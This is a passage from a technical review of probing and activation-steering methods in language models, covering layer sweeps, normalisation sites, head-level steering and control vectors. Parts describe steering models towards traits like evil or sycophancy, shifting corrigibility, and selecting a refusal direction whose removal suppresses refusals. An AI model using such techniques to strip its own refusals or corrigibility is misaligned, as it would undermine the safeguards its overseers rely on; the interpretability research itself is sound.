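A probe for whether the question concerned events after the model's training cutoff reached high accuracy in the early layers and stayed there. Accuracy in predicting whether the model would answer correctly peaked in the middle layers, even when only pre-cutoff questions were counted, but it had no clear peak on obscure pre-cutoff questions. For questions the model didn't answer correctly, accuracy in predicting whether it would refuse or give a wrong answer rose steadily to the last layer. The last point on each curve was taken after the final normalisation, not from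 the raw residual stream, so the change of site could explain part of the rise at the end.

These curves suggest roughly what a direction captures at each depth. Directions in early layers mostly reflect the words themselves. For example, nearly every question about events after the cutoff names a year, so a probe for the cutoff only needs to detect the year token, which attention has copied from a few positions back. Directions in middle layers can reflect properties that depend on several words and on what the model learned in training, such as whether a statement is true. To determine that, the model has to combine the statement's subject, relation and answer with stored facts.

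Directions from later layers increasingly reflect the next token. In Qwen3-1.7B, refusals often begin with "As", so a probe at the last layer could do well by detecting that this word comes next. One of Kazei's steering experiments supports this reading. When an edit pushed the model towards refusal, its answers usually began with a refusal phrase, but only about a third of them were refusals. Forcing the model to begin with the phrase, without changing any activation, produced the same share of refusals. The direction seems to capture the opening words more than whether the full answer will be a refusal.

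The curves don't show why accuracy for truth declines near the end. Later sublayers may cancel the information, or they may add so much else to the stream that the two classes overlap more. The information could also take a form that a linear probe cannot detect. Aiersilan found almost the same curves with small neural networks in place of linear probes, which is evidence against this last possibility, but 280 training examples are not many for a network to learn a complicated rule from.

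Even at a single layer, probe weights and the mean difference can point in quite different directions. Kazei measured a 63° angle between the two directions for refusal at the last layer of Qwen3-1.7B. At that layer, the activations for wrong answers vary most along an axis close to the mean difference.

### When the best layer is arbitrary

On the synthetic facts in Aiersilan's sweep, the linear probe for Llama was best at block 32 and the small neural network at block 28. This is weak evidence of where Llama represents truth, because the AUROC was 1.000 over several late blocks and, as Aiersilan notes, the choice among them is arbitrary. On HaluEval-QA, the AUROC for Llama was about 0.998 from roughly the 12th to the 24th block. Once a probe ranks nearly every example correctly, its AUROC can't show whether one layer separates the classes more widely than another.

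A perfect score can also mean that the dataset is too easy. The synthetic items come from only 78 facts about capitals, chemical symbols, authors and planets. With 400 items and a random split, most of these facts probably appear in both the training and the test data, so a probe could memorise them. Wu and Wei avoid this by keeping whole relations out of training.

When a probe performs about equally well across layers, reporting a range of layers is more informative than reporting only the best one. Kazei reports all layers within one standard deviation of the peak, and for the obscure questions this range covers nearly the whole network. Aiersilan estimates that using one fixed block per model would lower the AUROC by at most 0.02 compared with choosing the best block for each dataset.

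Choosing a layer by its score on the test data inflates that score. Aiersilan picks the block with the highest average AUROC over three runs, apparently on the same test split used for the reported score. That split has about 80 items. With 40 true and 40 false answers, an AUROC of 0.91 has a standard error of about 0.03, which is larger than many of the differences between neighbouring layers. Errors at neighbouring layers are correlated, so comparing the layers directly is somewhat more precise than this, but a difference of 0.005 is still not a good reason to prefer one block.

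The bias from selecting the best layer grows with the number of layers compared. If 29 layers have the same true accuracy and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the best measurement will be about 4 points too high on average. Correlation between layers reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. Kazei, who compares the best of 29 layers with the best of four simpler baselines, warns that margins within a couple of points of zero may come from this selection.

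The remedy is to choose the layer on separate validation data and then score the probe at that layer once on the test set. Mrykhin and Malykh do this for their linear probes, with 1,000 validation questions per dataset.

### Simpler explanations for a high score

A probe may detect something that merely accompanies the concept. Wu and Wei tested this on public safety datasets with a classifier that sees only which words and word pairs occur in the text. Its AUROC was between 0.70 and 1.00 on all 14 datasets where they could score it. A model's activations contain much of the same information from the first few blocks on, so a layer sweep on such data may produce a high, flat curve even if the model doesn't represent harm. Wu and Wei therefore built pairs that differ in only a few words, but spelling still revealed some of the answers for two relations in their truth test set, where a classifier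 reached 0.85 and 0.61 without a matching statement to compare.

Kazei compared every probe with classifiers that use only features of the question, such as its words, length, topic and expected difficulty. For predicting a correct answer in Qwen3-1.7B, the probe at the best layer beat the strongest of these classifiers by only 2.4 percentage points. The margin was 3.0 points on questions from before the cutoff and −2.5 on obscure questions. All three margins were within the variation between test folds, so the middle-layer peak for correctness may reflect the difficulty of the question rather than any internal estimate of the model's knowledge. The evidence is stronger for refusal, where the margin was 7.4 points.

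The result for correctness depends on the model. In Llama 3.2 3B, Kazei's probe beat the question features by 21 to 25 points on balanced samples from two trivia datasets.

*How Much is Left?* (Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison for a probe that predicts how many tokens a model will generate. The default probe joins the activations from all layers, so it doesn't show how accuracy changes with depth. For Llama-3.1-8B on maths problems, it predicted the length of the answer from the end of the prompt with an average error of 42.3 tokens, compared with 58.7 for always guessing the median and 50.5 for a regression on the prompt's words and length. Surface features thus account for half of the probe's improvement over guessing the median.

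During generation, the same kind of probe can estimate how many tokens remain. In Qwen3-4B, this estimate rose by about 73 tokens on average when the model wrote "Wait" and fell by 0.7 at comparable positions. Merzouk and colleagues point out that the probe may simply give a large weight to the word "Wait", so the rise is not clear evidence that the model predicts a longer response after detecting a mistake.

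### Random labels and control tasks

Another common check is to train the probe on random labels. On the maths problems, Merzouk and colleagues' probe for remaining length had an error of 34.5 tokens when trained on the true targets and 66.5 when trained on shuffled ones, close to the 70.2 from always guessing the same length. Abdelwahab and colleagues propose a similar control for concept probes, randomising either the training labels or the input tokens and then testing on the original data.

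These controls can reveal a mistake in the experiment, such as test labels leaking into training, but they can't rule out that the probe relies on surface features. If the labels are random, no feature of the text predicts them, so a probe will fail on new examples whether it normally relies on a concept or on a single word.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) designed a stricter test in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They assign a random label to each word in the vocabulary and keep it the same wherever the word occurs. A probe that can memorise words will therefore also succeed on new sentences. They call the difference between the two scores selectivity:

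selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Comparing probes by selectivity as well as accuracy can change which layer looks best. In ELMo, a language model that predates the transformers discussed here, Hewitt and Liang found that probes on the first layer were slightly more accurate for parts of speech, but probes on the second were much more selective. Their control tasks suit properties of single words, and it is less obvious how to assign random labels for the truth of a whole statement. Wu and Wei ran no control tasks and relied on their matched pairs instead.

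Limiting the size of the probe also makes memorisation less likely. Abdelwahab and colleagues reduced the activations to their main directions of variation and still got good accuracy with fewer than 80 weights, compared with 4,096 for a full probe on Llama-3-8B. However, a small probe can still use a simple surface cue.

Testing on a different dataset addresses that problem more directly. Mrykhin and Malykh trained linear probes on Gemma 3 12B to detect wrong answers in two of their three datasets, but the probes' AUROC on the third was only 0.51 to 0.57. By contrast, Kazei's correctness probe for Llama 3.2 3B kept about 81% of its advantage over a constant guess when applied to other question sets without retraining. If a probe fails this test, its best layer may be the best place to detect a feature of one dataset rather than the intended concept.

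### Information that the model may not use

A probe that passes all these checks still shows only that the information is available, because its training doesn't depend on what later layers do. Suppose the stream differs between true and false statements only along a direction d, and that every later sublayer and the output matrix map d to zero. A probe could then classify the statements perfectly, but removing d from the stream would change the output only through a small effect on the normalisation scale.

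A direction probably has some effect on a real model's computation, but the effect may be weak. The cutoff probe in Qwen3-1.7B is a plausible example, because the residual stream can carry the year from a question up to the last layer even if only a few early blocks use it.

To test whether the model uses the information, a researcher has to change it and observe the output. In a separate experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, Merzouk and colleagues added the length direction to the residual stream at layer 24, which made the answers longer. Subtracting it made them shorter. They chose that layer by trying steering at three layers, not by probe accuracy.

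## Comparing sites inside one block

In text classification, changing the site inside a block can improve a probe more than changing the layer. There is less evidence for this in steering, where some of the apparent effect of the site comes from using a different vector at each site.

### Eight sites in nine language models

Odonnat and colleagues trained probes at eight sites in every block of nine language models. The models have 1 to 12 billion parameters, and three come from each of the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. The 24 classification tasks cover 31 languages and include sorting news by topic and detecting sarcasm. Covering every combination of model, layer, site and task required more than 54,000 probes.

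For each task, the benchmark draws 8 to 16 labelled texts per class, trains a logistic regression probe on them, and measures its accuracy on other texts. It repeats this ten times. The probe's input is the average activation over a text's content tokens. The table gives the mean accuracy over all tasks for four of the models.

| Model | Residual stream, last block | Residual stream, 60% depth | LN2 output, 60% depth | Best site and layer |
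|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 57.6% | 58.3% | 61.1% | 61.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.9% | 61.3% | 62.3% | 62.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 56.6% | 55.5% | 58.6% | 58.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61.5% | 62.6% | 64.2% | 64.3% |

In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 blocks, 60% depth means the 19th block. For Gemma 3, "LN2" is the normalisation that feeds the MLP, not the module that Gemma's code calls `post_attention_layernorm`.

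Across the nine models, the LN2 output at 60% depth beat the residual stream after the last block by 2.44 points on average. Using the residual stream at 60% depth instead gained only about 0.5 points over the last block, and in the smallest Llama model it lost 1.1. Switching from the residual stream to the LN2 output at 60% depth therefore accounts for almost 2 of the 2.44 points.

The layer also matters. In eight of the nine models, the best change of layer within the residual stream gained at least as much as the best change of site within the last block. The two choices interact, so a researcher who tunes one after fixing the other can miss the best combination. Odonnat and colleagues report each option's gain as a share of the gain from the best site and layer in each model. The best residual-stream layer recovers 39.3% of that gain, the LN2 output at a fixed 60% depth recovers 86.0%,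 and the best LN2 layer recovers 99.8%.

The gain was large enough for Gemma 3 4B, without any fine-tuning, to match GritLM-7B, a larger model trained to produce text embeddings. However, LN2 at 60% depth improved accuracy in only 77.8% of the 216 combinations of model and task.

Odonnat and colleagues chose the site and depth on the same benchmark they used to score the rule. This is unlikely to explain LN2's advantage, because all nine models gained at least 2 points. The 60% depth is less certain, because it averages a best depth of around 70% in Qwen3 and near 50% in Llama 3 and Gemma 3. A researcher who had tested only Llama and Gemma would have recommended 50%. The 86.0% may also be too high or too low. Choosing the rule on the test scores inflates the rule's gain, but the gain it is compared with is probably inflated too, because each model's best combination is the highest of over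 a hundred noisy scores.

### Why the LN2 output might be easier to probe

Odonnat and colleagues found that the LN2 output was better than h_next, the residual stream after the block, across the layers. The LN2 output differs from h_next because it is normalised and because it comes before the MLP adds its output. Normalisation is the more likely cause of the advantage. The stream alternates between h_mid and h_next, so if position alone explained the advantage, every MLP would have to make the classes harder to separate and the next attention sublayer would have to undo the damage.

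The ranking of sites also suggests that normalisation helps. LN2 was the best of the eight sites in eight of the nine models, so in those models it beat h_mid, the unnormalised site at the same position, at every layer. Normalisation doesn't explain everything, because LN2 also beat the LN1 output, which is normalised too. LN1 has different gains and normalises the stream before attention rather than after it, and the ranking doesn't show how much each difference contributed.

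One possible reason why normalisation helps is the averaging over tokens. This is a hypothesis, not something that the experiment tested. Writing ĥ_t for the direction of token t's vector, the average over T tokens in the residual stream is

(1/T) · Σ ‖h_t‖ · ĥ_t

so each token's direction counts in proportion to its length. In a text of 20 tokens, one vector ten times as long as the others would supply 34% of the total length instead of 5%, whether or not its word matters for the classification. The average at the LN2 output is

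g ⊙ (1/T) · Σ h_t / RMS(h_t)

which gives all tokens equal weight before the gain g rescales the coordinates.

Odonnat and colleagues exclude special tokens from the average, including the start-of-text marker, which has the most extreme norm in many models. Qwen3's tokenizer doesn't add this marker by default, so the vector with the extreme norm may belong to an ordinary first word and stay in the average. Qwen3 also gained the most from LN2, at 2.8 points on average, compared with 2.2 for Llama 3 and 2.3 for Gemma 3. This fits the hypothesis, but the model families differ in many other ways.

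Another possible reason is the scale of the inputs. Logistic regression with a fixed penalty and at most 100 training steps gives different results when its inputs are larger or less evenly scaled. The protocol for the language models doesn't include standardising the coordinates first.

For image models, Odonnat and colleagues did standardise each coordinate, which cancels the effect of the gains, so the LN2 output and h_mid differ only in whether each token is normalised before averaging. Out of 270 combinations of model and dataset, LN2 was the best site in 9.3%, h_mid in 3.7%, and the MLP inner activation in 64.8%. The difference between LN2 and h_mid is only weak support for the averaging hypothesis, because neither site was often the best.

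So the best site can depend on the kind of model and the amount of training data. The MLP inner activation has several times as many coordinates as the residual stream. A probe trained on thousands of images may be able to use the extra coordinates, but one trained on 16 texts per class probably can't.

Researchers could separate these explanations for language models by scaling every token's h_next to length 1 before averaging, standardising the coordinates, and training the same probe. If LN2's advantage then disappeared, they could get the same accuracy from the residual stream. Until someone runs this experiment, the 2.44-point advantage is most relevant to probes trained on averaged activations with few labels. A probe on a single token may gain less from LN2 because it involves no averaging. Text classification results are also weak evidence about concepts such as truth or deception.

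### A steering vector on either side of a normalisation

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026) includes an experiment that tests a normalisation site by intervention. The researchers train each steering vector by reinforcement learning instead of computing it as a mean difference. They reward correct answers to maths problems and keep the model's weights frozen. In each run, they add one vector to the residual stream after one layer.

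The next table shows the average accuracy on six maths benchmarks for the last layers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose 28 layers are numbered from 0. Full fine-tuning reached 43.8% with sampled answers.

| Layer after which the vector is added | Sampled answers | Most likely token at each step |
|---|---|---|
| No vector | 14.3% | 24.8% |
| 22 | 35.5% | 37.1% |
| 23 | 20.9% | 31.4% |
| 24 | 21.1% | 33.4% |
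| 25 | 38.2% | 40.8% |
| 26 | 36.9% | 39.6% |
| 27 | 29.4% | 38.7% |

Vectors added after layers 23 and 24 did much worse than those added after neighbouring layers. To find out why, Sinii and colleagues trained new vectors at each step between the MLP of layer 24 and the MLP of layer 25. Performance largely recovered when they added the vector just after layer 25's input normalisation (at the LN1 output). They conclude that passing through this normalisation limits what the vector can do.

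The block equations suggest that this explanation is incomplete. The skip connections bypass the normalisation, so they also carry a vector added after layer 24 unchanged into the stream after layer 25. Training at layer 24 could therefore have found the vector that worked at layer 25 and produced the same addition there. Either the sublayers of layer 25 respond to that vector in a way that cancels its benefit, or the training settled on a worse vector.

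The vectors' directions are compatible with both possibilities. Sinii and colleagues measured how each vector shifts the activations at later layers and compared that shift with the vector trained there. The shift from the layer-23 vector has a cosine of 0.68 with the layer-24 vector, the highest for any two neighbouring layers in the model. Between layers 24 and 25 the cosine is 0.17, the lowest. The weak vectors at layers 23 and 24 are thus similar to each other, while the successful layer-25 vector points in a different direction. One test would be to add the layer-25 vector after layer 24 without further training. If it still worked, the problem would lie in the training.

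The experiment shows that training can find a useful vector at the LN1 output, but it doesn't show that a given concept direction works better there than in the residual stream.

The result comes from one normalisation in one model, which is too little evidence to conclude that steering vectors should generally be added after a normalisation. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, single-layer scores ranged from 20.1% to 24.7%, with no comparable drop before the last layer.

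### Moving a vector through the last block

Sinii and colleagues also compared sites within a single block. They took the vector trained after the penultimate layer, which enters the last block as part of h, and added it at later points without retraining. When added to h_mid, the vector skips the attention sublayer, and when added to h_next, it skips the whole block.

In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the vector kept more than half of its gain at h_mid, but at h_next it did only about as well as a vector trained for the last layer. The MLP was therefore responsible for much of the effect. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the vector kept about 70% of its gain at h_mid.

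The rest of the gain in Qwen came from a single attention head. Adding the vector to the queries or keys of any head made little difference, but adding it to the values of one particular head closed the gap. This doesn't require any change in which tokens the head attends to. The attention weights a_ij for each position i sum to 1, so adding the same vector s at every token gives

Σ_j a_ij · (v_j + s·W_V) = Σ_j a_ij · v_j + s·W_V

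where v_j is the value at position j and W_V the head's value matrix. Whatever the weights are, the head's output gains the constant s·W_V. The attention sublayer's contribution is then equivalent to another fixed vector added at h_mid.

In Qwen, a vector that Sinii and colleagues trained at h_mid scored 38.8%, and one trained before the block scored 36.9%. In Llama, the scores were 19.9% and 20.1%. The choice of site hardly mattered when the vector was trained for that site, but moving a trained vector from one site to the other lost a substantial part of its effect. A comparison of sites should therefore state whether it uses the same vector at every site or derives a new one at each.

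The penultimate-layer vector in Qwen made words such as "calculations" more likely than "solution". It also made line breaks and the markers that open Python comments more likely. Sinii and colleagues suggest that these changes may keep the model from ending its answer too soon.

The vector for the last layer acts directly on the token scores. In Qwen, it aligned most closely with the output weights for "To", and it changed probabilities most at the first token of the answer. Adding "To" to the end of each prompt without steering raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. In Llama, the corresponding token was "Step", but the vector's total effect was smaller.

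Judging a site by task accuracy alone can be misleading. At the last layer, a vector that mostly changed the opening word provided more than half of the benefit of full fine-tuning. Sinii and colleagues also compared how vectors from different layers shift the final activations in Qwen. The shifts from all earlier layers were similar to one another, with cosines of at least 0.75, while the shift from the last-layer vector had a cosine of about 0.21 with the others.

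### Attention heads as sites

A single attention head is a narrower site than a sublayer output. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) made head-level steering well known. The method trains a probe on each head's output to distinguish true answers from false ones, selects the heads with the most accurate probes, and shifts those heads' outputs in the truthful direction during generation.

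In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) choose heads by how much each contributes to the mean difference between answers given under system prompts that ask for a trait and answers given under neutral ones. They computed this difference for each of six traits (evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and defeatist) in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

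First they looked for the layer where the direction forms. The mean difference in the residual stream changed direction abruptly when the attention sublayer of layer 20 in Qwen, or layer 14 in Llama, added its output, and it stayed nearly constant after that. Steering the attention output at these layers strengthened the traits substantially, while steering MLP outputs had little effect.

Within the attention sublayer, they gave each head i a score:

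score_i = (d_i · W_i) · d_attn

Here d_i is the mean difference in the head's output, W_i is the part of the output projection that belongs to the head, and d_attn is the mean difference in the whole attention output. A head scores highly if it writes a large vector in the same direction as the whole sublayer. In each model, the same three heads scored highly for every trait: heads 3, 5 and 28 in Qwen, and heads 24, 30 and 32 in Llama, counting from 1. Izawa and colleagues call them style modulation heads.

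They also set high-scoring heads to zero while a system prompt asked for the trait. This sharply reduced the trait in Qwen, but removing random heads did not. Coherence and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, stayed stable. So the model normally uses these heads to express the traits, which a high score alone would not show.

### Five vectors, mostly added at one place

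Izawa and colleagues then compared steering at five sites. At each site, they varied the strength of the edit and had another language model grade the answers from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. The table shows the average trait score each site could reach while keeping coherence at 80 or above, for three cases where they tried to induce a trait under a neutral prompt.

| Site of the mean difference | Qwen2.5-7B, humorous | Llama-3.1-8B, defeatist | Llama-3.1-8B, hallucinating |
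|---|---|---|---|
| h_next | 17.8 | 40.4 | 26.4 |
| h_mid | 29.6 | 45.6 | 56.3 |
| Attention output | 28.9 | 50.6 | 36.3 |
| Style heads | 60.7 | 53.8 | 38.5 |
| Style heads and opposing heads | 41.1 | 43.3 | 25.9 |

The "opposing heads" are heads whose mean difference points against that of the whole attention output. Izawa and colleagues included them in case they helped keep the text coherent, but adding them lowered the score in all three cases.

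Each of the six traits was both induced and suppressed, which made 12 conditions per model. The style heads alone gave the best result in 11 of the 12 conditions in Qwen and 9 in Llama. The three exceptions in Llama were inducing evil, sycophancy and hallucination, where h_mid did best. Coherence fell most steeply at h_next.

Izawa and colleagues attribute the advantage to the site. In their view, the residual stream mixes information from all earlier sublayers, so an edit there amplifies content unrelated to the trait. But the equations show that adding a vector to a head is also an edit to the residual stream. If a researcher adds α·d_i to the output of each selected head, the output projection maps the additions linearly, and the result is

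h_mid′ = h_mid + α · Σ_i d_i · W_i

Adding the vector Σ_i d_i · W_i directly to h_mid at the same tokens would have the same effect. Adding a vector to the attention output is also equivalent to adding it to h_mid. Four of the five rows in the table therefore describe additions to h_mid that differ only in the vector.

So the advantage of the style heads comes from a better direction, not from keeping the edit out of the residual stream. A mean difference taken from the whole stream includes everything that differs between the two sets of answers, such as topic and word choice, while one taken from three heads includes only what those heads write. This supports the idea that unrelated content in the vector causes damage.

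This lets a researcher compute the vector from the heads, multiply it by the output projection once, and steer with ordinary residual-stream code. The equivalence holds for Llama and Qwen but not exactly for Gemma 3, which normalises the attention output before adding it to the residual stream. It also doesn't hold for setting a head to zero, because that removes a different vector at every token.

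The comparison of h_next with h_mid is the only one in the table that changes where the vector is added. The trait score was higher at h_mid in all three cases, and more than twice as high in Llama's hallucination case. The block's own MLP processes an edit made at h_mid but not one made at h_next. However, the vectors also differ, because the mean difference at h_next includes that MLP's output. Testing each vector at each site would separate the effect of the vector from the effect of the site.

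Measured side effects also depend on the test used. When Izawa and colleagues steered the residual stream in Qwen, MMLU accuracy fell by no more than 0.5% for five of the six traits, even at strengths where the text had become incoherent. Comparing sites on MMLU alone would have missed this damage. When the aim was to induce a harmful trait, edits based on the residual stream sometimes lowered scores on MMLU and on a test of instruction following less than edits based on the style heads did.

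The finding of three style heads in one layer may also be specific to models of this size. Izawa and colleagues found style heads in Gemma-3-12b-it and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct too, but those heads were spread over several attention layers.

### The missing test of normalisation sites

Odonnat and colleagues compared probing at normalisation outputs with probing in the residual stream across many layers and models. None of these studies makes the same comparison for steering. Sinii and colleagues tested one normalisation in one model. Izawa and colleagues computed mean differences after the normalisations but did not steer there. They describe those vectors as functionally equivalent to vectors from the residual stream, but this is only approximately true because the learned gain changes their direction. Vu and Nguyen do steer at normalisation outputs, but they justify these sites mainly with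 geometric arguments.

The probing result can't replace this test. The LN2 output may be easier to probe, but an edit there affects the model only through that block's MLP.

A fair test would compute mean differences at h_mid and at the LN2 output from the same texts, then increase the steering strength at each site until coherence falls to the same level. A third condition would divide the LN2 vector by LN2's gain and add the result at h_mid. If that worked as well as the vector computed at h_mid, any remaining difference between the sites would come from the edit's path through the model rather than from its direction.

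## Steering at one layer after another

In a steering sweep, a researcher makes the same kind of edit at each layer in turn and scores the text the model generates. The best-known sweeps found the largest effects near the middle of the network. Later sweeps have also found large effects at other layers, partly because models differ and partly because studies differ in how they set the steering strength, compute the direction and score the answers.

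### How a steering sweep works

For each layer, the researcher computes a direction from labelled examples, adds it to the residual stream at that layer while the model answers new prompts, and measures how much the target behaviour changes. The researcher should also check that the output is still fluent and measure side effects, for example by testing accuracy on unrelated tasks. As a control, the researcher repeats the edit with random vectors of the same length.

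To make steering strength comparable across layers, a researcher can scale each vector by the norm of the activations at its layer. Layers may still respond differently when their activations are rotated by the same angle, so a careful researcher tries several strengths at each layer and compares layers at strengths that cause the same level of side effects.

### Contrastive activation addition

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, set the pattern for many later layer sweeps. They build pairs of prompts that contain the same two-option question but end in different answer letters (A or B), one for the answer that shows the behaviour and the other for its opposite. The steering vector for each layer is the mean difference between the paired prompts' residual-stream activations at the answer letter. During generation, they add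 a multiple of this vector at every token after the prompt.

"Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition" tested seven behaviours in Llama 2 Chat, including refusal, sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts) and corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown). It steered at each layer in turn, with steering-vector multipliers of −1 and 1, on 50 held-out questions per behaviour. The effect was largest around layer 13 of 32 in the 7B model, and usually at layer 14 or 15 of 40 in the 13B model.

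The size of the effect varied between behaviours. At layer 13 of the 13B model, adding the corrigibility vector raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. Adding the sycophancy vector lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.60.

Panickssery and colleagues scaled the vectors for all behaviours to the same length within each layer but kept the natural differences in length between layers. They point out that using one multiplier at every layer could have skewed the choice of layer, since different layers may need different strengths. They also seem to have chosen the layer using the same 50 questions on which they report the effects, so the reported effects may be slightly inflated. The peaks are unlikely to be due to chance, though, because all seven behaviours peaked at similar layers.

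### The peak in newer models

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, repeated the experiment with the same seven behaviours, more strengths and separate data for choosing and testing. Raj first tried multipliers of −1 and 1 at every layer, then eight multipliers from −2 to 2 at the nine layers around the best one, and selected the layer with the largest sum of the best increase and the best decrease in the behaviour. In a 32-layer model, this two-stage sweep takes 136 runs per behaviour instead of the 256 for a full grid, but it could miss a layer outside those nine that needs a multiplier far from 1.

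| Model | Layers in the model | Selected layers, counted from 0 | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 32 | 11–13 | 35–42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 32 | 12–16 | 39–52% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 32 | 13–15 | 42–48% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 28 | 17–19 | 63–70% |

The peak in Llama 2 therefore remains when the strength can vary. But in Qwen2.5, all seven behaviours have later peaks, and a researcher who copied layer 13 from Llama 2 would steer four to six layers too early. The 109 distinct combinations of layer and strength that Raj selected shifted the probability of the matching answer in the intended direction by an average of 0.125 on the validation questions and 0.124 on the new test questions.

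In another experiment, Raj adds the vector for one behaviour at different depths, always at 20% of the local norm, and measures the change in each of the other six behaviours. The average absolute change was about 0.036 near 42% depth and between 0.006 and 0.016 at six other depths from 25% to 75%. Differences in norm between depths can't explain this peak. The peak also means that unwanted effects on other behaviours can be largest at depths where steering works best, so a strong effect is not enough to recommend a layer. These figures pool the four models, so they don't show whether the peak comes later in Qwen2.5.

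### Source layer, edited layer and tokens

An ordinary sweep computes the vector at layer l and adds it at layer l, so the direction and the place of the edit change together. Panickssery and colleagues separated them by adding the layer-13 vector of the 7B model at all other layers. The vector worked at many of them and had an even larger effect at some earlier layers, but the effect dropped steeply around layer 17.

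The effect may be larger at earlier layers because activations there are shorter, so adding the same vector changes their direction more. But the drop at layer 17 is too abrupt for activation length to explain. Either the model represents the behaviour along a different direction by then, or it has already used the information. Panickssery and colleagues suggest the second explanation, and two of their other results support it. The ordinary sweep, which uses each layer's own vector, also peaks around layer 13. Vectors from different layers are also more similar to one another in the second half of the model than in the first, so the direction probably doesn't change quickly enough to explain the drop.

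The vector also depends on the tokens used to compute it. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) varied these tokens in three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Their 20 targets included mentioning a concept such as coffee, writing in a given style, refusing, and giving nonsensical answers. A run counted as a success only if another language model judged that the answer showed the target and was still readable. For each type of source text, they searched over source layers, edited layers and steering strengths, and kept the best score.

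| Source text | Last token only | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that asks for the behaviour, no answer | 47.6% | 33.3% |
| Prompt and an answer that shows the behaviour | 24.8% | 42.6% |
| Answer only | 21.6% | 19.8% |

The best vectors came from the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. The common method of averaging activations over text that already shows the behaviour produced the worst vectors. Ye and colleagues conclude that a useful vector captures what the model is about to do rather than what it has already written.

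The three kinds of source text also differ in content, so the table alone doesn't prove this. In a cleaner test, with tasks such as giving the opposite of "big", vectors from just before the answer steered far better than vectors averaged over text that already contained the answer, "small". Ye and colleagues also took the vectors averaged over prompt and answer and removed the part along a direction computed from states just before the behaviour. Steering success then fell by 8 to 22 percentage points, so these vectors had worked partly because they contained that direction.

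Reporting only the best score from a large grid makes all the percentages too high. The ranking is more reliable, because the last prompt token still beat the answer average when Ye and colleagues chose the layers and strength on separate validation questions. A low curve in a steering sweep may therefore come from a poor choice of tokens rather than from layers that are hard to steer. Contrastive activation addition uses an intermediate position, the answer letter, where the model has the choice in its input but has not yet written any text based on it.

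### Random directions and stricter controls

Raj tested the selected settings against three kinds of control vector, with 20 vectors of each kind per setting.

| Vector | What it shares with the real vector | Average gain | Settings where the real vector beat the controls' 97.5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real steering vector | – | 0.124 | – |
| Random direction | length | 0.001 | 105 of 109 |
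| Shuffled labels | length, examples and method | 0.001 | 79 of 109 |
| Random direction, adjusted strength | size of the effect on unrelated prompts | 0.003 | 92 of 109 |

A random vector of equal length is the easiest control to beat. In a space of several thousand dimensions, it is almost perpendicular to any direction the model uses, so it may disturb the model much less than a real steering vector does. In the third control, Raj corrects for this by scaling each random vector until it changes the next-token predictions on unrelated prompts about as much as the real vector does. Raj measures this change with the KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more.

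For the shuffled-label control, Raj swaps the two members of each pair with probability one half before averaging, then scales the result to the original vector's length. This control has an average gain near zero but is harder to beat in single cases, probably because the swaps rarely cancel exactly. If slightly more than half of the pairs keep their order, a small part of the real direction remains, and the rescaling enlarges it. Some shuffled vectors will therefore steer towards the behaviour and others away from it, so the spread of such controls matters as well as their mean.

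Raj ran these controls only at the selected layers. Comparing whole curves would require running the controls at every layer, since a layer that responds strongly to the real vector may also respond strongly to random ones. The first stage of the sweep partly controls for general damage because it scores each layer by the difference between adding and subtracting the vector. Damage that moves the score the same way in both cases cancels out.

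### A selection rule for refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, chose a direction for each of 13 chat models with a rule that combines effect and side effects. The candidates are mean differences from several token positions at every layer, so the rule selects the layer and the position together. *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) gives the conditions that a candidate has to meet:

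- Adding it on harmless prompts must produce refusal, with a score above 0.
- Removing it must change the next-token prediction on harmless prompts by a KL divergence of less than 0.1.
- It must come from a layer below 0.8L, where L is the number of layers.

The rule then selects the remaining candidate whose removal reduces refusal the most on validation prompts. The selected direction must therefore have a causal effect both when added and when removed, which few random vectors would have.

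The score threshold of 0 is meaningful if the score is the log-odds of refusal, where 0 means that refusal and compliance are equally likely. If the score were the share of refusals, a single refusal would be enough to pass.

In a 32-layer model counted from 0, the depth limit excludes layers 26 to 31. The limit is meant to avoid directions that mainly correspond to output tokens, since a vector near the end of the model could score well just by changing the first word of the answer. Because the rule excludes late layers, it can't provide evidence that they are bad for steering.

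The thresholds can also leave very few candidates. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) applied the rule to Qwen 2.5 7B and found only one combination of layer and token position that could induce refusal with acceptable side effects. A slightly stricter limit might have left none. When only one layer meets the chosen limits, neighbouring layers may still be almost as effective.

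### Almost equal gains at layers 6 and 47

A multilingual sweep seems to contradict the middle-layer rule. In *Strengthening Target-Language Features*, Wang and Koehn (2026) steered Gemma-3-12B towards the language of the question. They built the steering vectors with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to split activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. For each language, they selected the three features that differed most from the other languages' average.

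They tested all 48 layers on XCOPA, a set of questions with two possible answers, in nine languages. Layer 6 gave the largest average gain, 13.9 percentage points. Layer 47, the last layer (counting from 0), came second with 13.4. They used layer 47 for the main experiments because the last layer is easy to identify in any model. On the test questions, steering there raised accuracy from 54.5% to 65.8%.

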